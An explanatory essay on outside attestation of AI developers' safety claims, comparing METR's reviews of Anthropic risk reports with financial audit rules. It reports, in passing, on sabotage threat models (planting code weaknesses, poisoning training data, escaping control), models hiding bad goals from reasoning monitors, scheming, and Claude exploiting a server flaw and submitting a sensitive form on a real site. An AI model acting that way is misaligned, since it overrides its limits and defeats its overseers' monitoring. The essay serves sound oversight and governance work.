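# Third-party attestation in place of published AI safety evidence

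## What an attestation is and why developers withhold evidence

An AI company can publish a claim about the safety of its models, keep some of the supporting evidence secret, and let an outside body examine that evidence and say publicly whether it agrees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic removed some technical details before publishing the report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the complete version and other internal material, not all of which is public. In its published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that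 the risk was low.

METR's verdict is an attestation, a public statement by an outside body on whether evidence it has examined supports someone else's claim. The developer makes the claim and holds the evidence, and the attester examines that evidence and makes the statement. The reader, who may be a regulator, customer or journalist, has to decide how far to believe the claim without seeing all the evidence. Shareholders are in a similar position when they read a financial auditor's opinion, because they never see the working papers it rests on.

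### Claim, criteria, evidence and conclusion

The claim is the statement under examination, and its scope limits what a reader can conclude from the attestation. Anthropic made its claim in a risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. The report covered sabotage by the model along nine pathways, including planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping from the company's control. It did not cover the risk that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so METR's agreement that the risk was low does not apply to biological weapons.

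Criteria are the standard the attester uses to judge the claim. Accountants have written rules for this, which AI developers mostly lack. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they were not arguing that Anthropic had met a level of risk fixed in advance. With no threshold to apply, METR used its own scale. It graded the major claims on whether the information was adequate and the reasoning rigorous, then stated whether it agreed. It reserved the grade "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

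An evaluator may judge the risk from a model to be low and still think the model has crossed a threshold its developer set. A section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI systems automating research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader told only that METR agreed about the risk would not learn that the threshold might have been crossed.

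The evidence behind an attestation is whatever the attester examined, published or not. For the 2025 review, METR received the unredacted risk report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests (which check whether a model pursues goals its makers did not intend), and the material Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 fell below an internal danger threshold for autonomy. METR also sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. It published a list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but could not publish the answers.

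After weighing all this, the attester reaches a conclusion, which is rarely unqualified agreement. METR agreed with the overall claim about Opus 4 but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general arguments supporting it. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn in training to act on bad goals without writing them down, in which case people reading its written reasoning would notice little. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

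An evaluator's conclusion can also go against the developer. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk. This judgment concerns Anthropic's argument and leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

### Misuse and commercial sensitivity

Developers give two main reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive.

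A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards is a clear example of information that could be misused. Publishing it would let outsiders confirm that the weakness exists, but would also give the method to everyone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic lets American and British government institutes look for such vulnerabilities so that it can fix them.

In the 2025 risk report, for example, Anthropic withheld a commercially sensitive estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate therefore reflects both spending on hardware and progress in methods, which a competitor would like to know. It also mattered to the safety argument, because it helped Anthropic rule out a dramatic jump in capability from an earlier model,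 Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR thought the redaction was appropriate and said that the only redacted content material to its assessment was this estimate and some details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. But METR could not directly verify the estimate and relied on Anthropic for it, so readers who rely on METR on this point are also relying on Anthropic.

The two reasons for withholding evidence, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, do not deserve equal deference. Withholding a recipe for misuse helps protect the reader, while commercial secrecy protects the company, partly to the reader's detriment. In 2025, METR accepted the commercial reason only after weighing it against the public interest. Its impression was that disclosure would have helped transparency or safety only marginally, or would have harmed them. The two reasons can also overlap. A developer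 may say that revealing its secrets would speed up rival AI companies, which is a commercial worry and also a safety worry for anyone who thinks the race itself is dangerous.

Secrecy can cover even evidence that the outside body produces itself. The contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define the company's confidential information to include the outputs of its unreleased models and any work that an evaluator creates by using those models. Evaluators have to adapt their own practices to such terms. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

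### Testing, reviewing and investigating

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs, and a reader needs to know which of them the outside body did.

One job of third parties is to test a model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside groups to measure, among other things, how well the model worked on long tasks without help, whether it schemed against its overseers and how useful it was for planning laboratory work. The testers chose their own methods. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Testing shows how a model behaved under particular conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the developer's wider case for safety holds. A test of the finished product doesn't cover the company's earlier internal use of the model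 or its procedures. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

Another job is to review the developer's argument. Here the outside body takes the developer's own tests and reasoning and asks whether they support the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this "confirmation". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), reviewers may:

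- run the developer's tests again to see whether the results recur;
- examine whether the tests measure what they should, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology;
- trace the whole chain of reasoning from the test results to the safety claim.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to examine its testing methods. Its staff had trained the model towards dangerous abilities to estimate how far a malicious user could get. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had the reviewers criticise its methods and results over several weeks, and changed its procedure in response. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reading a method will not expose errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

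METR's 2025 review covered a whole argument and took about two months. An earlier draft listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Other reviews are less thorough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report and described the result as "relatively lightweight". Both titles include the word "review", so that word is a poor guide to how much checking took place.

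The remaining job is independent investigation, in which investigators choose a question and gather new evidence to answer it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field needs this more than verification, because companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, likens the task to ordinary science, in that investigators form hypotheses about risk and find inventive ways to test them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, METR set out to assess the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

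Strictly, only a review of the developer's argument is an attestation. A test produces evidence that others can cite, and an investigation ends in the investigator's own claim. But when an investigator relies on evidence that the developer will not release, readers are in the same position as with an attestation. They have a conclusion from someone who has seen the evidence, but they cannot see it themselves.

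### Supplementing evidence or replacing it

In October 2025 the redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred in the text. The public version still contained test results, observations of the models in use and a description of the safeguards. METR's attestation supplemented this evidence. A sceptic could use the public version to argue with METR and to judge whether METR reasons well.

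An attestation replaces evidence when the decisive material stays secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came close to this. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

The kind of trust readers need varies along this range. Cotra recommends "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the evidence behind a conclusion as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but would have less need to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. When an attestation replaces the evidence, readers must trust both the evaluators' honesty and their judgment, and their judgment may be harder to trust. By METR's own account,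 much of the redacted evidence in the 2026 assessment had several plausible interpretations.

### Who attests

Outside examination began on a small scale. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI had outside groups test its models before release, and it has regularly summarized such work in system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. In October 2025, METR reviewed a whole risk report. A year later, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which meant company equipment, workspace and internal tools for six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

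Most of the attestations described so far come from one nonprofit, METR. Donations fund it, though AI companies also give it access to their models. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that few organizations could do this work rigorously and securely, so a reader who wants a second opinion may not find one.

Government institutes are another kind of attester. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its outside evaluators. They bring knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and other national security matters that a company may lack. In classified fields, the examiner can hold information that the developer is not allowed to see, which reverses the usual imbalance.

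Commercial firms began evaluating AI developers more recently. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator in October 2026, together with SecureBio, a group that specializes in biological risks. A firm paid by the companies it assesses is in much the same position as a financial auditor.

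## How financial audit opinions handle evidence readers never see

Every year listed companies publish their accounts with an auditor's report that may be only a page or two long. The auditor bases the report on unpublished working papers, such as bank confirmations, interview notes and tests of sampled invoices. Accountants have detailed rules about what the report must contain and when an auditor must refuse to issue it. In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. Many other countries adopt or adapt standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

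### The standard report, line by line

The PCAOB's *AS 3101* prescribes the contents of a clean American audit report, including the title, "Report of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm". The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, although the company's managers prepared the accounts.

The auditor begins the report with the opinion, naming the company, listing each financial statement covered and giving the dates. The opinion doesn't cover anything else, such as the chief executive's letter in the same annual report. Most readers look for the next sentence, in which the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances, in conformity with a named set of accounting rules. The word "material" leaves room for small errors. The named rules, usually generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP)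 in the United States, are the criteria for "fairly", which would otherwise mean whatever the auditor took it to mean.

In the next part, "Basis for Opinion", the auditor states that management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion on them. The auditor also states that the audit followed PCAOB standards, so the report refers to two sets of rules, one for the company's figures and one for the auditor's work.

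The auditor then states that it assessed where error or fraud might have distorted the accounts, examined evidence "on a test basis" (by sampling), and evaluated the accounting principles and management's main estimates. This wording barely changes between companies, so readers learn what an audit is but almost nothing about how this one went. The auditor also states that it is registered with the PCAOB and legally required to be independent of the company. The report ends with the firm's signature, its city, the date, and the year it began auditing the company.

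IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015) sets out an international report with much the same parts but more warnings. Auditors must tell readers that their assurance is not a guarantee, and that fraud is harder to detect than error because people who commit it may forge documents or collude. They must not date the report until they have enough evidence to support it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

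A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level", which the standard does not quantify. Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts.

Limited assurance takes less work than an audit. American listed companies publish quarterly accounts, which their auditors review but do not audit. The reviewer mostly questions staff and looks for inconsistent figures. The firm then reports, in the PCAOB's wording, that it is "not aware of any material modifications" that the accounts need.

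An auditor who had looked at almost nothing could truthfully write that statement, so its value depends on how hard the auditor looked. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, tries to set a minimum. The work must be enough to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". This still allows anything from slightly better than nothing to slightly short of an audit.

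*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, explains that practitioners apply the same materiality at both levels of assurance, so limited assurance does not tolerate larger errors. They take smaller samples for limited assurance, so a material error is more likely to remain.

AI attesters have no agreed labels of this kind. METR's evaluators informally gave readers the same sort of warning when they called one of their 2026 reviews "relatively lightweight".

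### Materiality, with numbers

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors set a materiality threshold, as a sum of money, before they start testing. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 320* (2015), the Australian version of the international standard, gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. Auditors may choose higher or lower figures.

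Suppose a manufacturer reports revenue of $500 million and a pre-tax profit of $40 million. If the auditor sets materiality at five per cent of profit, it is $2 million. One per cent of revenue would have given $5 million, so the figure depends heavily on which benchmark the auditor chooses. The auditor then sets a lower working figure, performance materiality, because small errors can add up and some will escape detection. The standard leaves that figure to professional judgment. Here the auditor might choose $1.4 million and plan the tests around it.

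The tests turn up three errors, all of which inflate profit:

- $0.9 million of sales that the company recorded too early;
- $0.7 million of warranty costs that it left out;
- $0.6 million of stock that it overvalued.

None of the three errors reaches the $2 million threshold, but they total $2.2 million, so the auditor cannot give a clean opinion while all three remain uncorrected. The company corrects the early sales, which lowers its reported profit to $39.1 million and leaves $1.3 million in errors, below the threshold.

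The auditor still has to ask what those errors conceal. Suppose the company's bank may recall a loan if pre-tax profit drops below $38 million. The reported figure of $39.1 million is above that line, but the correct figure, $37.8 million, is not. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, lists compliance with loan agreements among the reasons a numerically small error may be material. A small error may also be material if it turns a loss into a profit, triggers a manager's bonus or hides an unlawful transaction. The staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step, but not as a substitute for analysis. They are especially wary of small errors that managers make on purpose, since managers who bother to shift a figure presumably believe that investors will care about it.

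The American report does not have to include the $2 million threshold. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study of the thresholds auditors actually used, relied on documents that the eight largest accounting firms had submitted to the PCAOB for inspection. Most earlier researchers had to infer the thresholds from corrections that companies disclosed. In Britain, auditors of listed companies publish the threshold.

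AI risk has no obvious equivalent of pre-tax profit from which to take a percentage. METR's grade of "critical" is close to the idea of materiality, but it is based on what would change METR's mind, and a regulator or customer might set a different threshold.

### The four opinions

An auditor who finds the accounts fair gives an unqualified opinion, also called a clean or unmodified opinion. The three other types are the qualified opinion (the accounts are fair "except for" a stated matter), the adverse opinion (they are not fair) and the disclaimer (the auditor gives no opinion). The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out how auditors choose among these three.

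| What the auditor found | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| There was not enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

Effects are "pervasive" if they spread through many parts of the accounts, affect a substantial proportion of them, or concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the rest.

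The PCAOB's *AS 3105* includes examples of a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer. In the qualified opinion, the company has left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet, and the auditor states how much the omission changes each figure. In the adverse opinion, the company values its property by appraisal and mishandles its deferred taxes, which distorts its inventory, property and retained earnings. In the disclaimer, the company never counted its inventory and no longer has the records for its older equipment.

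Several rules in AS 3105 prevent auditors from softening bad news. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is not forceful enough. An auditor who believes the accounts are wrong cannot decline to give an opinion by issuing a disclaimer. When an auditor does issue a disclaimer, it cannot approve selected items or list the procedures performed, because reassuring details could overshadow the refusal.

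An AI evaluator would tend to do the opposite, describing every test at length and then saying that no overall conclusion was possible. That seems right for researchers, who can judge the tests for themselves. The accountants' rule suits readers who can't judge the tests and may mistake a long list of them for approval.

### When management withholds evidence

Auditors call it a scope limitation when something stops them from getting evidence they need. A fire may have destroyed the records, or the auditor may have arrived too late to watch the stock count. The case closest to AI attestation is the one in which management refuses access. Under ISA 705, an auditor who meets a serious restriction after accepting the work must then go through these steps:

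1. Ask management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, tell the board or whoever else oversees the managers, and look for another way to get the evidence.
3. If that fails, and any undetected errors could be material but confined, qualify the opinion.
4. If the errors could be pervasive, withdraw from the audit where the law allows it, and otherwise disclaim.

Under the PCAOB's blunter default, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. A client's refusal deserves more severe treatment than the loss of records in a fire because managers can choose what to hide, while a fire destroys records regardless of what they show.

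The wording of a qualified opinion also matters. In the American model, an auditor who could not obtain evidence about a company's investment in a foreign affiliate finds the accounts fair except for any adjustments that the missing evidence might have shown to be necessary. Writing "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit" would be unacceptable, because readers would learn that the audit was limited but not which figures might be wrong.

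Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who cannot reach the promised level of assurance must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw if a qualified conclusion would not be enough. The rule covers both reasonable and limited assurance, so a practitioner cannot avoid it by offering less assurance.

AS 3105 distinguishes evidence that does not yet exist from evidence that management withholds. No one can prove today how a lawsuit will end, for example, and the standard does not treat that as a scope limitation. Management estimates the outcome, and the auditor judges whether the evidence that is available, or should be, supports the estimate. If management has withheld relevant evidence, the auditor must consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion.

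Much of the uncertainty about AI is like uncertainty about the outcome of a pending lawsuit. No developer can prove how a model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen, but an attester can still judge whether the safety argument fits the known facts. A developer's refusal to show training records or internal test results, however, would be a scope limitation.

METR's reliance on Anthropic's estimate of effective compute in the 2025 review was a borderline case. METR disclosed that it could not verify the figure, but an auditor with no other way to check a material figure would also have had to state the exception in the opinion itself, where someone who read only one sentence would find it.

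### What stays secret, and from whom

Readers of an audit opinion normally do not see the evidence behind it, since auditors owe their clients confidentiality and do not publish their working papers. But if evidence is withheld from the auditor, the auditor may be unable to give a clean opinion. The IAASB's documentation rule requires working papers clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the significant judgments.

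In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) select audits and read the files. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, requires yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections of smaller firms at least every three years. The PCAOB's public reports describe deficient audits without naming the companies audited. Investors never see the working papers, but they know that someone outside both the company and the audit firm may read them.

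Auditors also tell readers where the audit was difficult. These areas are called critical audit matters under the American standard and key audit matters under the international one. Under AS 3101, a critical audit matter is one that the auditor raised, or should have raised, with the board's audit committee, that relates to material accounts or disclosures, and that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The value of a recently acquired business is a typical example. The auditor must explain why the matter was critical and how the audit dealt with it, and must identify the relevant part of the accounts. Reporting a critical audit matter does not alter the opinion or replace a qualification that the auditor should have made.

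Under the American rule, the auditor need not reveal information about the company that it has not published, unless readers need it to understand why a matter was critical or what the auditor did about it. The international guidance suggests that the auditor instead encourage management to publish the missing information itself.

The IAASB's ISA 701, the standard on key audit matters, lets an auditor leave such a matter out of the report when the law forbids disclosure, for example because publicity could prejudice a money-laundering investigation. The auditor may also omit one, "in extremely rare circumstances", if the expected harm from disclosure outweighs the benefit to the public. Management may argue that disclosure would damage its negotiations or competitive position, but the auditor has to weigh the harm independently, inform the people who oversee management and record the reasons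 in the file. The harm exception does not apply to anything the company has already made public.

Readers do not find out when an auditor has used this exception. The standard report includes a general notice that auditors may omit a matter in such circumstances. If the auditor omits the only key audit matter, the model wording is that there are "no key audit matters to communicate", which is also the wording for when none existed. An AI attester gives readers more information than this by publishing a redaction summary that states who could remove material and whether the removals affected the findings.

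Auditors may also disclose less about difficult judgments over time. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, the average number of critical audit matters per report has been falling at audit firms of all sizes. The board is researching why. Companies' accounts may have become easier to audit, or auditors may have learned to report less.

### Restricted SOC 2 reports and public SOC 3 reports

Accountants who examine computer systems can issue one report for informed customers and another for everyone else. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed both as part of its SOC (System and Organization Controls) family. For example, a cloud-storage company asserts that its controls meet the institute's criteria for security, and an accounting firm examines that assertion.

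A SOC 2 report contains the audit firm's opinion and a detailed description of the system. A type 2 report, which covers a period of operation, also lists the controls, the firm's tests of them and the results, including failures. Only customers, regulators and others who know enough to interpret a SOC 2 report may use it, and companies usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A SOC 3 report is based on the same criteria and is open to anyone, but it leaves out the tests and their results.

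The details left out of a SOC 3 report can affect a customer's decision. A SOC 2 report might show that three of 25 former employees in a sample kept working passwords for a week after leaving. The accounting firm might still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the lapse, but a hospital that stores patient records with the company could decide that the lapse was unacceptable. If the hospital had only the SOC 3 report, it would see the clean opinion without learning of the lapse, so it couldn't make that judgment.

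This arrangement resembles AI attestation more closely than an audit of accounts does, because much of the system being examined stays private along with the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for AI, with auditors giving complete reports to a developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Several of its authors work at evaluators that might do such auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the recommendation. But the SOC reports show that confidential findings can be shared with selected readers without being published. A large customer or a regulator offered only the public version of an AI attestation has good reason to ask for the longer one.

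### What makes a short opinion credible

Investors have little evidence of how well an auditor did a particular job, so they rely mostly on the institutions around the auditor, starting with common accounting rules. Because companies prepare their accounts under these rules, "present fairly" means roughly the same thing across clean opinions.

Licensing keeps out unapproved audit firms. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* treats accounts as "not audited" if the firm that audited them has not registered with the PCAOB, and it treats an annual filing that contains them as substantially deficient and late. This hurts the company as well as the firm, so the company has a strong reason to check that the firm is registered.

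Independence rules exclude auditors who have a stake in the audit's outcome. AS 1000 requires independence in appearance as well as in fact, so an auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would doubt the auditor's impartiality. The audited company still pays the auditor, a long-standing weakness that independence rules limit but do not eliminate.

Investors who buy shares in an American public offering can also sue the auditor over material errors in the accounts it certified. The auditor's main defence is to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. This liability gives a firm a financial reason to refuse to give an opinion it doubts, and a reason to keep its wording close to the standard text.

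Inspection, described above, tests the auditor's work while the evidence stays secret. Investors can also learn that a clean opinion was wrong from a later public restatement. When a company discovers a material error in past accounts, it issues corrected ones, and the auditor's new report must draw attention to the correction. Over the years, these restatements give an audit firm a track record.

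### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Companies publish their audited accounts and keep only the evidence behind the figures secret. An analyst can therefore compare a company's margins with a rival's or notice that unpaid invoices have doubled, and sometimes catches what the auditor missed. Readers of Anthropic's 2025 risk report could examine the published version in a similar way. A developer that publishes little more than its conclusion is more like a company that releases no figures and says only that its profits are satisfactory and that an auditor agrees.

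Accounting rules are also comparatively settled. Standard-setters keep revising the rules for auditors, but everyone knows in advance which version will apply. The IAASB (2025) has amended several of its reporting standards, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. ISAE 3000 defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what it would have reported by measuring properly against the criteria. A developer has no such criteria for measuring a risk it describes as "very low, but not fully negligible", so an attester who disagrees with that phrase can hardly show that it is misstated.

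Accounts contain forecasts too, so this difference is easy to exaggerate. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad, and its auditor can only judge whether the estimate is reasonable. Reviewing a risk report resembles that part of an audit. The bank's auditor has the easier job, though, because many of the other figures in the accounts can be checked against cash and contracts, and within a few years it is known whether the loans were repaid.

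Financial accounts also describe a period that has ended, while AI systems keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about one may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat the finding as lapsed when those conditions change.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, roughly analogous to limited and reasonable assurance for accounts. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. On this scale, AI attestation still falls short of financial audits, which already aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material fraud.

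The table compares what supports AI attestation in 2026 with what supports financial auditing. Proposals in the last column are from Brundage and colleagues unless otherwise noted.

| Support | AI attestation in 2026 | How it could acquire the support |
|---|---|---|
| Public claim | Has it in part; developers decide how much to publish | Developers could commit to a minimum, or legislators could require one (not from the proposal) |
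| Shared criteria | Mostly lacks them; standards are at an early stage | Auditors judge developers against their own safety policies, regulations and industry best practice |
| Licensing | Lacks a counterpart to PCAOB registration | An accreditation programme with several tiers |
| Independence rules | Has evaluators' own policies, but no common code | Compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors |
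| Legal liability | Has general law, but no regime built for AI attesters | Legislators could set a duty of care; the proposal itself favours legal protection for auditors who follow best practice |
| Inspection | Lacks a body that routinely reads attesters' files | A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB |
| Later correction | Has voluntary updates only | Findings that lapse automatically when their assumptions fail |

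Some of this could be done without new law. ISAE 3000 already covers non-financial claims, and competent practitioners who are not accountants may use it if they accept ethical and quality-control rules at least as strict as those for accountants. An AI evaluator could adopt its definitions and its rule on withheld evidence now, though the missing criteria would still limit what the evaluator could conclude.

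Inspection may be the most useful audit safeguard to copy, because it adds a check without publishing anything. It would require files that an outsider could follow, and contracts that let the attester show them to an inspector. Confidentiality terms as broad as OpenAI's could prevent that disclosure.

Correction by later events will be the hardest part of financial auditing to reproduce for AI safety. A company that has overstated its cash eventually fails to pay somebody, which exposes the error. But suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at one in 1,000 and the true chance is one in 20. There is still a 95% chance that the year passes without a catastrophe, in which case an attester who agreed with the developer will look as reliable as one who gave the correct figure. Attesters can build a track record only on claims that events can refute within a reasonable time,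 such as a claim that a monitoring system catches a stated share of the attacks that testers plant.

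## Deciding whether to attest a claim or publish its evidence

A developer that wants outsiders to believe a safety claim can publish the evidence, show it privately to an attester, or combine the two. The right choice depends on the claim. If the claim is that a company ran a particular test, an attester can confirm it, and readers lose little by not seeing the logs. They lose much more if the claim is that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because experts can disagree about what the same evidence shows.

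### The case for attestation

In October 2026 Anthropic presented outside evaluators as a way to be publicly accountable while keeping some secrets. It shows them confidential information, including about computing power and training, and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

Some of the information a developer withholds belongs to other organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the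 real-world impact to be minimal, but readers can hardly check that without knowing whose systems Claude reached. An attester with the names and the logs could check it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone would not be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. This last point is probably the best argument for attestation, because an attester with wide access can sometimes see what a company left out of its published evidence, while readers can't. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

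An attester can also catch mistakes in a developer's summary of its own evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR (2026), which had non-public material as well as the report, found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected to the survey's small sample size.

Showing secrets to an attester gives thieves another place to look for them. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Publication would still expose far more, so this risk is a reason to choose attesters with good security and only a weak argument against attestation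 itself.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that much of the talk about verifying safety claims is premature. She is concerned with loss of control, the danger that AI systems will undermine human control or seize it. Nobody has a settled method for measuring this danger. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean that a model behaves well, or only that it learned in training to do well on such benchmarks. Even forecasts for the next few months are uncertain, because AI systems that help improve their successors might suddenly become much more capable. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an attester could confirm every claim a company had made and still miss the main danger.

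She gives three reasons for preferring evidence transparency.

One reason to publish the evidence is that developers could learn from each other. A company that wants to copy a rival's way of monitoring its models needs enough detail to do so on its own systems. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange such details in private, so they learn mainly from what the others publish. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' risk reports for this purpose, but she thinks the reports contain too little practical detail.

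Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set safety standards. At present they know too little about what happens inside the companies to do so. Their incentives also differ from those of company employees, because they have less to gain from faster development but would be harmed as much as anyone by a catastrophe.

If evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods, readers could also evaluate the evaluators. Outsiders who see only a verdict can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. An explanation would let other scientists find the weak points, and a company would gain less by choosing a lenient evaluator.

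Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and have to negotiate redactions that protect intellectual property. Her example is METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still believes that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

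Her hope that developers will learn from each other conflicts with one of Anthropic's reasons for secrecy. When Anthropic redacted METR's November 2026 assessment, it told METR that it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. It is hard for a company to publish what would make a rival safer (how it monitors its agents, for instance) while withholding what would make the rival faster (such as a training recipe), because the two overlap. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with past dealings with AI companies said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

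Cotra's argument also changes how to read Brundage and colleagues' two reasons for attestation. Confidentiality is a reason to withhold evidence, but the need for expert interpretation is not, because experts outside the company could interpret the evidence if they had it. That need is a reason to provide an attester as well, for the many readers who aren't experts.

### Where the two cases conflict

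Cotra thinks verification is a valuable job for third parties. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include the auditor's reasoning, though the public might get only a summary or a redacted version. So both sides want a mix of attestation and publication. They differ more over whether anyone can yet settle the most important claims by applying agreed criteria.

Five days after Cotra's essay appeared, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators working inside AI companies verify or falsify the developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. The proposal concerns loss of control through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend. Cotra, however, considers this subject too immature for verification.

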